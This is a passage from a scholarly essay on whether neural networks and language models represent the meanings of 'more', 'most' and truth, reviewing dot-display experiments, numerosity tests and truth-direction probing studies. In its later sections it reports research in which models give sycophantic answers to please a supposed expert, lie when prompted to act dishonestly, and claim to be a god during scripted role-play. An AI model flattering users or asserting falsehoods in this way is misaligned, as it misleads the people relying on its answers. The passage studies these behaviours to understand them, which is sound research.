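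O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'*, copied the human task more closely. Their pictures had up to 22 dots, ratios from 1:2 to 9:10 and the same four arrangements that Pietroski and colleagues showed people. They trained their networks on 18,000 pictures and tested them on another 3,600, each labelled with the truth value of "Most of the dots are blue". Four of the networks were standard image classifiers of different depths. Another four processed each picture as a series of 4, 8, 16 or 24 small glimpses. Depth and number of glimpses stood in for the time a person has to look.

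O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld considered the shallowest classifier and the 24-glimpse network the most human-like. The table compares the two models' fitted values of w with those for people.

| Arrangement | People | Shallowest classifier | 24-glimpse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | .32 | .36 | .52 |
| Scattered in pairs | .33 | .26 | .34 |
| Columns with colours mixed | .30 | .05 | .08 |
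| Columns sorted by colour | .04 | .01 | .05 |

The clearest mismatch is in the mixed columns. With 10 dots of one colour and 9 of the other, the fitted values predict that people are right about 60 per cent of the time when the columns are mixed and 97 per cent when each colour has its own column. The predicted figures are 94 and almost 100 per cent for the classifier, and 83 and 93 per cent for the 24-glimpse network. The glimpse networks did significantly worse on mixed columns than on sorted ones, but the difference was much smaller than for people. People seem to have compared the lengths of the columns, which works only if the colours are sorted. The networks had about 4,500 training pictures of each arrangement, so they could have learned a method that also suited mixed columns.

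Arranging the dots in pairs also helped the networks, though it had not helped people. By the reasoning applied to people, this would be evidence that the networks used pairing. The classifiers and the glimpse networks both process pictures with convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring points. Kuhnle and Copestake had suggested that such a network might cancel out neighbouring objects of different kinds, which would be a form of pairing, but they warned against trusting such guesses. However, the arrangement might equally have made the dots easier to separate.

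The similarity in w is not strong evidence of a similar mechanism either. On randomly scattered dots, the three deeper classifiers had w values between .08 and .09, while the shallowest had .36. A researcher who can vary the depth has a good chance of finding one network near the human value. Matching the pattern across all four arrangements is harder, and none of the eight networks did so.

### Labels that contain the answer

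In both studies, the researchers told the network whether the sentence was true of each training picture. Next-token prediction is almost the opposite, because its loss has no term for truth. The results show that a network trained on truth values can make errors that depend on the ratio between two numbers. They don't show what happens in a model trained only to predict text. They also give a reason to be cautious in interpreting such errors, since a network can evidently make them without having learned language as people do.

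The 2019 networks were also limited because they never received a sentence. Their input was a picture and their output was "true" or "false". If O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld had used the sentence "More of the dots are blue", the labels and the trained networks would have been the same, so the difference that Knowlton and colleagues found between "more" and "most" could not have appeared. FiLM did receive captions, but it learned their words only from whether the captions were true or false of pictures. Nothing in its training would have taught it to treat two captions differently if they were true of the same pictures.

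A language model is a better subject in this respect. It learns "more" and "most" from different contexts, and people who represent the words differently may have left traces of that difference in their writing. An experiment on a language model could therefore detect the difference, if researchers can design a suitable one.

### Numbers and quantifiers in newer models

Many recent models combine a language model with an image network, so researchers can show them pictures without first training them on the test sentence. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) compared five such models with 240 people, 40 in each of six languages. Each picture contained 100 shapes, some black squares and the rest white circles. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, and also estimated the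 proportion of squares, so the researchers could separate mistakes about the picture from differences in how participants used the words.

People in all six languages used "most" most frequently when they estimated the proportion at 91 to 100 per cent. For o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, two models trained to reason at length before answering, the most common range varied between languages but always lay between 51 and 70 per cent. For the three models without this training, it was 51 to 60 per cent. One of the three, GPT-4o, used "most" at almost every proportion, so it sometimes used the word where the truth condition isn't met. Half of its uses fell between 40 and 70 per cent.

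The other differences are weaker evidence about truth conditions. "Most of the shapes are squares" is true at both 60 and 95 per cent, so a person and a model could agree on when it is true but disagree on when it is the best of four descriptions. The three models without reasoning training also tended to underestimate proportions above a half, which may have lowered the range in which they most often chose "most". In four of the six languages, the reasoning models' choice of "most" changed with the proportion at a rate that did not differ significantly from people's.

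Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, studied vaguer expressions, such as "few", "many" and "a lot of". They collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of how accurately a sentence described a photograph, then compared these with the probabilities that models gave to the same sentences. For "a lot of", the correlations ranged from .54 for LLaVA-OneVision to −.21 for Molmo. These results came from prompts to describe the amount of some object in the picture. With a more general prompt to describe the picture, the similarity to people's ratings disappeared.

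Other studies test counting. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reported only modest accuracy for even the best of its models on pictures with up to 20 shapes, and particular difficulty when a picture contained several kinds of object. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reported that two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were still more than 80 per cent accurate with 60 dots. The largest displays in Knowlton's experiment on accuracy had 49 dots. The newest models may therefore have no trouble with displays that contain too many dots for a person to count in a fifth of a second.

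Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, describe the errors in the most detail. They showed seven open models 10,800 artificial images of 1 to 100 objects and asked them to choose the number from 12 options. Overall accuracy ranged from 16 to 84 per cent. The four best models averaged 95 per cent for 1 to 4 objects, 86 per cent for 5 to 20 and 52 per cent above 20. All seven underestimated numbers over 50.

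These errors differ from the human pattern. Above four, the options were 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100, each about one and a half times the one before. Accuracy fell sharply as the numbers grew, and the average error rose from 4 per cent to about 17 per cent of the true number. If a model's noise grew in proportion to the number, as people's does, these options would all be about equally hard to tell apart. Much of the error is also consistent underestimation rather than noise, so a single Weber fraction would describe the models badly.

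None of these studies compares wordings that are true of the same pictures. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) adapts a test from developmental psychology for models that accept pictures, but it covers "all" and "some", which have different truth conditions. No published study seems to test a language model on "more" and "most" with the same two-colour displays to see whether it treats the two words as people do.

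### Conditions for using a human test

For the dot experiments to work on a language model as they do on people, four conditions have to hold.

- Different specifications of the same truth condition predict different errors.
- Researchers know the processing limit behind those errors from evidence that doesn't involve the word.
- The test material did not appear in the model's training.
- The response depends on how the model represents the word, and not just on its skill with the prompt.

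A network that makes no errors does not meet the condition about errors. O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld's three deeper classifiers were almost perfect on every arrangement except randomly scattered dots, so most of their results could not distinguish one procedure from another. Making the displays larger or less clear could solve this problem. But the argument from errors to meaning also relies on the Interface Transparency Thesis, which concerns a bias in how people verify sentences. Kuhnle and Copestake point out that training adjusts a network to do well at its task, so the network may learn to change its method to suit the picture. Researchers would therefore need evidence that a network has such a bias, for example that it keeps using a less accurate procedure with one word even though it uses a better one with another.

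New test material is easier to provide. O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld tested their networks on new pictures, but generated them with the same program as the training pictures. Kuhnle and Copestake's test was stricter, because their networks had trained only on randomly placed shapes and were then tested on shapes arranged in pairs or separated groups. A language model's training text may include papers about the dot experiments, so if researchers ask it which picture best suits "most", it may repeat the published answer. Newly generated displays mostly avoid this problem. The word "most" can't itself be new to the model, because the model would then have no meaning for it that researchers could test.

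The condition about responses rests on a distinction between performance and competence, which Millière and Buckner take from cognitive science. A model can succeed without the relevant ability because it was trained on the test items or because a superficial pattern gives the right answers. It can also fail because of a demand unrelated to that ability. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example. The model Mistral-7B was right exactly 50 per cent of the time when asked which of two numbers written in digits was larger, because its answers followed the position of the options. Yet its activations arranged numbers by size. The base version of another model, Llama-3-8B, also scored 50 per cent when comparing quantities, although its activations arranged numbers at least as well as those of the post-trained version, which scored 78.5 per cent.

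Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the probabilities a model gives to sentences, which doesn't require the model to follow instructions. But Wong and colleagues did this and still got different results from different prompts. A difference between "more" and "most" would be convincing only if it remained when the wording and the order of the answers changed.

### Text-only models and noise

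The condition about known limits is the hardest for a text-only model to meet. Psychologists have measured people's number sense independently, so they can predict how much an extra estimate should reduce accuracy, but a text-only model has no known counterpart of that sense. If a prompt says there are 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones, the model receives exact numbers. Subtracting 22 from a total of 31 gives 9, with no added noise, so direct comparison and subtraction predict the same answer. If the model makes a mistake, the cause might be how it splits numbers into tokens, an unusual phrase or the form of the question. Without knowing which, a researcher can't use the mistake to choose between specifications.

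Cacioli tried to measure a limit of this kind by asking three small models to compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The estimated Weber fractions were .20 for Llama, .18 for Qwen and .53 for Mistral. The first two are in the human range, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from .04 to .36 for Llama and from .04 to 1.53 for Qwen. The data are therefore compatible with both models comparing quantities very precisely, and also with Qwen being almost unable to compare them.

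Llama's errors also differ from human ones. It was right 75 per cent of the time when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5 per cent, and 89 per cent of the time when it was three times as large. A person with a Weber fraction of .20 would be right about 57 per cent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. With plain digits, Llama was right in 99.9 per cent of trials. Much of its difficulty must therefore have come from interpreting the expressions rather than from a noisy sense of quantity.

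In a second paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli looked for noise in the activations themselves. He placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five sentences each, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and measured how much the activation for each number varied between sentences. Along the direction that tracked size, a tenfold increase in the number reduced this spread by 18 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Cacioli concludes that this is the opposite of human noise, since the spread of human estimates would grow tenfold.

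The difference is partly a matter of scale. The models space numbers roughly logarithmically, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. A fixed distance on this scale corresponds to a fixed percentage, so a constant spread means an error that grows in proportion to the number. If the spread shrinks by 18 to 38 per cent on the logarithmic scale, it still becomes six to eight times larger in ordinary units. The human spread also increases, but tenfold.

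A deeper problem with treating the spread as noise is that a trained network computes the same activations whenever it gets the same input, whereas a person who sees the same dots twice may estimate two different numbers. The activations may vary between sentences just because the sentences differ. Cacioli describes the measure as a proxy, and found that the activations of common numbers varied most, probably because common numbers appear in more kinds of context. So the study measures something about how the models represent numbers, but it doesn't establish a limit that could make subtraction less accurate than direct comparison.

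### Measuring a model's limits

The lack of a known limit need not rule out the experiments, because researchers can examine a model much more closely than a person. They can record an open model's activations, change some of them and add noise of a chosen size, so they can measure the model's limits instead of borrowing an assumption from psychology. They can also impose a limit if the model doesn't have a suitable one. O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld did something similar by varying the depth of their networks.

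Fu and colleagues have begun some of this work. They trained simple classifiers on activations from each stage of their models, and could recover the number of objects from an early stage of the image network both in models that count well and in models that count badly. The two groups diverged mainly in the language model, which suggests that many errors arise after the number has been encoded. But this evidence is only correlational. If the errors do arise in the language model, a limit measured in the image network would be the wrong one for predicting mistakes about "most".

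Cacioli's interventions show why finding a number in the activations isn't enough. In Llama, changing an early layer along the direction for size altered the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as changing it in a random direction. In a later layer, where numbers were arranged most neatly, the change had hardly more effect than a random one. The model apparently didn't use its clearest representation of number to make comparisons, although the intervention could have missed a more complicated use of it. Researchers who study "most" would therefore have to measure the limit in whatever states affect the model's judgements about "most". They would have to repeat the measurements for each model, whereas for people they can rely on decades of work on one number system.

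### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal and has no results yet. A current open model that accepts pictures would be shown new displays of blue and yellow dots. At least 55 per cent of the dots would have the same colour, to avoid the dispute over whether "most" requires more than a bare majority. The model would have to answer without writing out its reasoning, because it could otherwise count the dots one by one.

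1. Without using "more" or "most", researchers ask the model for the number of blue dots, the number of yellow dots and the total, in separate prompts. They increase the number of dots, or blur the pictures, until the model often makes mistakes.
2. They use these estimates to predict the model's answer for each picture under direct comparison and under subtraction.
3. They show the same pictures with "More of the dots are blue" and "Most of the dots are blue", and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". They vary the prompt, exchange the colours and reverse the order of the answers.
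4. They find activations that carry the total and change them, while leaving the estimates for the two colours as they were. If "most" involves subtraction and "more" doesn't, this should affect the answers about "most" much more.

Suppose a picture has 44 blue dots and 36 yellow ones, and the model estimates 40 blue, 35 yellow and 82 in total. Direct comparison gives the answer "true", because 40 is greater than 35. Subtraction gives "false", because it leaves 42 dots that aren't blue. A single picture like this would distinguish the two procedures, whereas the human experiments had to rely on average accuracy. Using the model's actual estimates would also remove the need to assume that errors are independent. Errors that weren't independent complicated the human results.

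The intervention in the last step needs a control. The sentence "The blue dots are more than half of the total" mentions the total, so changing the activations for the total should affect judgements of it. If it doesn't, the researchers have probably changed the wrong activations, and they can't conclude anything from the lack of an effect on "most". They should also try random changes of the same size. If the results fit neither procedure, the model may be using something other than number, such as the area each colour covers.

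A text-only version could test a base model, trained only to predict the next token. The prompt would be a long list of the words "blue" and "yellow" in random order, followed by "Most of the words are" or "More of the words are". Researchers would compare the probabilities of "blue" and "yellow" as the next word. To measure the limit, they would follow the same lists with text that calls for the number of each word and the total. Long lists should produce mistakes even though the input is exact, because the model has to extract the numbers from many separate tokens without writing down a count. Only a pilot study could establish whether these mistakes would be regular enough to distinguish the procedures.

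A positive result from the base model would also bear on how children learn "most". Knowlton's results left open whether built-in limits or subtle clues in what children hear lead them to represent the word as adults do. A language model presumably lacks a child's built-in limits, so if it subtracted for "most" and compared directly for "more", the clues would have to be in its training text. That text, however, contains far more words than any child hears. If the model treated the two words alike, the clues might be missing from the text, or the model might have failed to use them.

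## Whether anything inside a language model represents truth

If a prompt describes 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones, a model will probably answer "false" to "Most of the dots are yellow". We can't tell from the answer alone whether some state inside the model separates false sentences from true ones. Several research groups have looked for such a state by reading and changing a model's activations. To interpret their results, we need to know what it takes for an activation to represent something, and whether the state they found tracks truth or something that usually goes with it.

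### Carrying information and using it

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. She divides a network at one layer, so that the part before it turns the input into activations and the part after it turns those activations into an output. On her account, the activations represent a feature of the input, for a given task, if they carry information about the feature, the network uses that information to do the task, and the activations can misrepresent the feature. The third condition raises the separate question of what makes a state right or wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition and objects that tying a representation to one task makes explanations less general.

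Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if the model's activations differ between nouns and verbs and that difference affects its classification.

A probe tests the information condition. Researchers record activations for inputs they have labelled, train a simple classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier labels the new inputs well, the activations carry information about the label. But a powerful enough classifier could learn to work out the label from other information in the activations, a concern that motivates *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers often take a poor score to mean that the feature is absent, when it may be present in a form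 that the classifier can't detect.

Researchers test the use condition by intervening on the model's activations. In the intervention Harding calls "ablate", they remove the information about one feature and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model was using that information, it should do the task worse. Researchers can also replace the information, for example by changing singular to plural, and check whether the output changes to match.

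### The board in Othello-GPT

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates both tests with Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

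Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent, so the activations carried information about the board. But the activations might have contained only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from them. To rule this out, they changed the activations so that the probes would read a different board. The model's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal series of moves could have produced it. This is good evidence that the model used the board state the probes had found.

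Goldstein and Levinstein mention later evidence from Lin and colleagues (2024) that some of the model's success comes from a collection of heuristics alongside a model of the board. To give an invented example, a local rule might be that if black has just played D3, white holds D4 and black holds D5, then D4 turns black. With enough rules like this, the model could keep track of most boards without any general rule for trapping discs.

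The result of the intervention stands despite this finding, because the two conditions concern what information a state carries and what effect it has, and a network can meet them however it computes the state. But local rules may fail in unusual positions, so the finding weakens the claim that the model has learned Othello as a whole. It also means some predictions may not depend on the board state at all.

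Othello is an easy case in one way, because the moves determine the board. Researchers therefore always know the right label for each square, and few other features would match those labels on every square. It is much harder to find a set of sentences in which the true ones have only their truth in common.

### The arithmetic of a truth direction

To look for a truth direction, researchers give a model many statements that they have labelled true or false. For each one they record an activation h, often at the last token, and subtract the average activation μ. A linear probe multiplies each of the remaining numbers by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

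p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Training adjusts the weights w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The truth direction is the direction these weights define in the space of activations. A simpler way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a network's activations contained only two. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the statement names a city and the country it is in, and −2 if it names a city and the wrong country. A researcher trains a probe on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia". Their activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the resulting truth direction gives the second number twice the weight of the first.

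| Statement | Activation | Total with weights (1, 2) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.99 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −5 | 0.01 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |

The probe classifies both training statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, because it relies mainly on whether the city and the country match. If the researcher had trained it on all four, the average would have been (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones. The probe would then have used only the first number and classified all four correctly. The network contains a perfect truth direction in both cases, but the researcher finds a different direction when training on only the first two statements.

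### Early claims and the trouble with "not"

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that searches a model's internal activations, without labelled data, for a direction that gives opposite results for a statement and its denial. A direction that tracks truth would do this, but so would one that tracks what most people would say. The next year, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on labelled statements and reported that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that linear directions separating true from false statements also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

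Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negated statements, and the classifiers failed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trace this kind of failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 32 layers. They trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new plain statements almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 mistook true for false and false for true in nearly every case. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement.

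At layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated statements accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, while a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements accounted for about 10 per cent. The two were about equal at layer 12, and by layer 16 the second accounted for more. Researchers who examine different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

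Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the state usually matches the truth about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it respects logical relations, so that it doesn't count both a statement and its denial as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: it affects what the model does.

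These standards add two demands to Harding's, coherence and uniformity. A state could carry information about whether statements about cities are true, and affect the model's answers, without meeting either. The probes for plain statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and", so the middle layers of Llama do fairly well on coherence, but uniformity has proved harder to achieve.

### Counting and arithmetic

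Poulis and colleagues score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect score is 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

Their counting task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Judging these is similar to judging "Most of the dots are blue" from a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, close to chance. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on new ones, so the activations did carry information about which counts were correct. For a list of two, a model can check whether both cities are in the country without really counting, and performance on the counting task itself dropped as soon as the list had three cities.

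Poulis and colleagues infer from the probe's score of 0.82 that the model can do the task, and conclude that inability doesn't explain the failed transfer. But at that score, the probe still ranked a false statement above a true one in 18 per cent of pairs. They did not compare the activations with the model's own answers, so the model may have miscounted many of the lists. Activations can't separate true statements from false ones if the model hasn't computed which are which. Researchers could measure how much of the problem comes from miscounting by letting the model count in writing before they read its activations.

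The arithmetic results are similarly mixed. A probe trained on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on average at separating true from false statements about cities. Statements about sums and cities share almost no vocabulary, so this is some of the best evidence for a shared truth direction. But a probe trained on sums with two operations scored less than 0.65 on sums with three.

The wording of the prompt also affects the probes. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts were almost at right angles to the earlier ones. With the question added, probes trained on sums also worked better on statements about cities. The model was about to answer the question, so the second set of probes may have picked up its upcoming "yes" or "no".

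### Facts, fiction and flattery

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used about 1,200 statements each for definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction (where "Peter Pan can fly" counts as true), and 4,000 examples about ethics. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

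Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did badly on two other sets, scoring about 0.55 on both. For the first set, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a sycophantic lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert. In the second set, true and false statements followed a prompt that told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person".

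For the second result, Ying and colleagues counted a true statement from the "dishonest person" as a lie, because it went against what the user expected. A probe that tracked truth should therefore have scored close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations close to 1. The score was near 0.55, which fits neither.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of statement don't recover it. The experiment does show that a probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence against such a direction. But the general probe had to rank true statements higher in the ordinary sets and false ones higher in the "dishonest person" set, so it was tracking what the researchers counted as honest in each situation rather than plain truth.

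Post-training seems to affect how these states are arranged. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a model uses its truth directions. They changed the activations of a smaller Llama model along various truth directions and measured the effect on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they calculated the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions for particular kinds of truth increased the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and a general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio rose by about 5 per cent in the first case and fell by about 7 per cent in the second. The model may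 use the specific directions a little, but this evidence is far weaker than that from Othello-GPT, where changing the model's internal representation of the board changed which moves it predicted.

### When the direction reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and read the model's activations as it processed each "yes" or "no". This let them examine how the model represented answers it would not have produced on its own.

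Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. Its accuracy on general questions dropped from 99 per cent to 12 per cent, and the truth direction reversed, with false answers now scoring higher than true ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect which answer the prompt called for. The researchers then trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. To do well on both, it had to rely on something that stayed the same when the required answer changed.

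The new direction also reversed during longer conversations. In one scripted conversation, the model described the power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. The probe continued to rank true answers above false ones for general science questions, but it came to rank false answers higher for questions about chakras. The model's own answers to the chakra questions fell from 78 per cent correct to zero. Similar changes occurred in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, although the researchers had to assume which answers were true. In a scripted argument about consciousness between two copies of the model, the direction reversed each time the speaker changed.

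Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its knowledge did not change. The switching supports this, since a person arguing both sides of a debate doesn't change her mind with every speech. But we would expect her to have some state that reflects what she believes throughout, and this probe did not find one in the model. The model may have no such state, or a probe may need to be trained on role-play as well to find it, as the probe of Ying and colleagues had to be trained on sycophantic lies.

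Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found a reversal between layers as the model processes a single prompt. They gave models true and false statements with an instruction either to be honest or to lie, and computed a separate truth direction for each instruction. The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they began to separate at about layer 9 and were nearly opposite by the later layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction.

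To look for causes, Yang and colleagues averaged the activations of a few attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens, in the lying condition and copied these averages into the honest one. This moved the model's answers towards lying and rotated the truth direction. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that one causes the other.

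This is the best evidence so far that one model has both a state that tracks the facts and a later one that tracks its answer. However, Poulis and colleagues found that, in the same Llama model, probes trained on plain statements responded to negation in the wrong way until about layer 10. The statements Yang and colleagues quote are also plain, so part of their early "truth" may be a match between words, such as "lions" and "pride". Repeating the experiment with negated statements would test this.

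### Four things a probe may have found

A direction in a model's activations that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" may track truth, what most people say, what the text presents as true, or what the model is about to assert. All four give the same result for ordinary facts in an ordinary prompt, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing cases where they differ.

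Lying and opposite-day prompts change the model's answer without changing the facts, so they separate truth from what the model is about to assert. The results suggest that directions from later layers, or from probes trained without such prompts, mostly track the model's answer.

In fiction, role-play and reasoning from false premises, a text can treat a sentence as true when it isn't. Peter Pan doesn't exist, so on a strict reading "Peter Pan can fly" isn't true of anyone. Ying and colleagues found that their probes transferred between fact and fiction, which suggests that the probes tracked agreement with the relevant texts, whether encyclopedias or stories. Yet Lampinen and colleagues found that a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the truth direction, whereas role-play on other subjects reversed it. A sentence's presence in the prompt is therefore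 not enough to make the model treat it as true. It seems to matter whether the model has been made to speak as someone who believes it.

Tracking how reliable a text is can help a model predict the next token. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues argued in 2025 that truth directions can arise because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. In the puzzle book, the 300 misprinted captions were scattered at random. If they had filled one chapter, a model that detected the chapter's unreliability could have predicted the captions better. Its state would have carried information about truth, but only because it identified the kind of text.

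To separate truth from what most people say, researchers need to test probes on common mistakes, such as "Bats are blind". None of the four studies from 2026 seems to include this control. New sums help a little. Probably nobody has written down most of the longer ones, so a probe can't succeed on them by tracking how often people repeat a statement. Probes did worst on these sums, but the models may have failed to work them out, so this result doesn't show that the probes rely on popularity elsewhere.

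A better experiment would vary all four properties at once. Researchers can vary truth and popular opinion by choosing the statements, and the other two by changing the prompt. For example, the prompt might contain a story in which bats see perfectly, followed by an instruction to contradict the story. The model should then be about to assert that bats are blind, which many people say but is false both in the story and in reality. With statements for all 16 combinations of the four properties, researchers could estimate how much each property contributes to a probe's score, and then use interventions to find out which of the corresponding states the model uses.

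### What each account can conclude

If Stone and Stojnić are right, a sentence's context and the history of its words are enough to give it a truth condition, whether or not probes find a truth direction in the model that produced it.

A truth direction also wouldn't show that a model knows any truth conditions. If a reliable friend marked every sentence on a page of Swahili as true or false, someone who doesn't know the language could sort the sentences perfectly without understanding them. To know a sentence's truth condition, they would have to know how its truth depends on the facts. Researchers could test a model for something closer to this by describing 31 dots and increasing the number of blue ones. If the model's state tracks the truth condition of "Most of the dots are blue", it should change when the number of blue dots rises from 15 to 16.

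Even a perfect truth direction would miss the differences that matter most to a mentalist. On any two-colour picture, "More of the dots are blue" and "Most of the dots are blue" are either both true or both false, so the direction would not distinguish them. If a model specifies "more" and "most" differently, the evidence has to come from other parts of its activations.

A conceptual role theorist might find the direction more useful, because what a thinker infers depends partly on which sentences she accepts. But the lack of such a direction would not show that a model lacks concepts. The probes that Poulis and colleagues used could detect only linear patterns, and only at the last token. Even if there were no pattern to detect, a model could still move reliably from "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal" without any single state that marked both sentences as true.

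## Whether states trained for prediction can be right or wrong

A probe can show that an activation carries information about how many blue dots a prompt mentions, and an intervention can show that the model uses this information. Neither shows that the activation could be wrong about the number. Philosophers usually consider the possibility of error essential to representation, and a standard example about a frog illustrates why.

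Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to argue against the theory that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. A certain neural state makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Flies cause this state, but bees occasionally cause it too. On that theory, the state would represent flies or bees, so it would be correct both times. If a speck of dirt also caused it, we could add dirt to what the state represents, and the frog would still never make a mistake. Looking at how the frog uses the state doesn't reveal a mistake either, because the frog shoots out its tongue every time.

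### What a state is for

The most popular solution, which Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske, Nicholas Shea and others have developed, appeals to function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart that has stopped. Similarly, a state in frogs makes them shoot out their tongues. If frogs have this state because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies. When a bee causes the state, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly.

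This history can come from learning as well as evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that learning can also preserve a state because of what it does, so a state that an animal acquired last week can have a function. The theory therefore applies to trained networks, at least in principle.

Evolutionary history doesn't always settle what a state represents. The flies that fed the frog's ancestors were also food, and small dark moving things, and evolution would have favoured a detector under any of these descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about choosing between such descriptions, since a theory of content only has to help explain behaviour. This is reasonable for frogs, but the choice can matter a great deal for language models. "What is true" and "what people will accept as true" usually fit the same answers, and a user would want to know which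 of them a chatbot's states track.

### What prediction selects for

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argued that language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. Such a model's function is to extend a text in a probable way, and its success depends only on the text. Its states could be wrong about which word comes next, but not about dots. In the puzzle book, for example, training penalises a model for predicting the true word on the pages with the misprint. Butlin contrasted these models with chatbots that have a further task, such as diagnosing a patient and recommending a treatment.

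Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees with Butlin about models trained only to predict, though he notes that Butlin has since modified his position. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no word refers to anything. The model would presumably learn to predict this language as well as one whose words do refer, so success at prediction can't by itself give a model's states content about the world.

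*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors (2024)* questions where this argument should stop. A computer running a language model multiplies and adds numbers. We describe it as predicting tokens because training rewarded it for doing so, and the paper argues that the same kind of reasoning can justify a further description. But this reasoning only allows for a further function and does not identify one.

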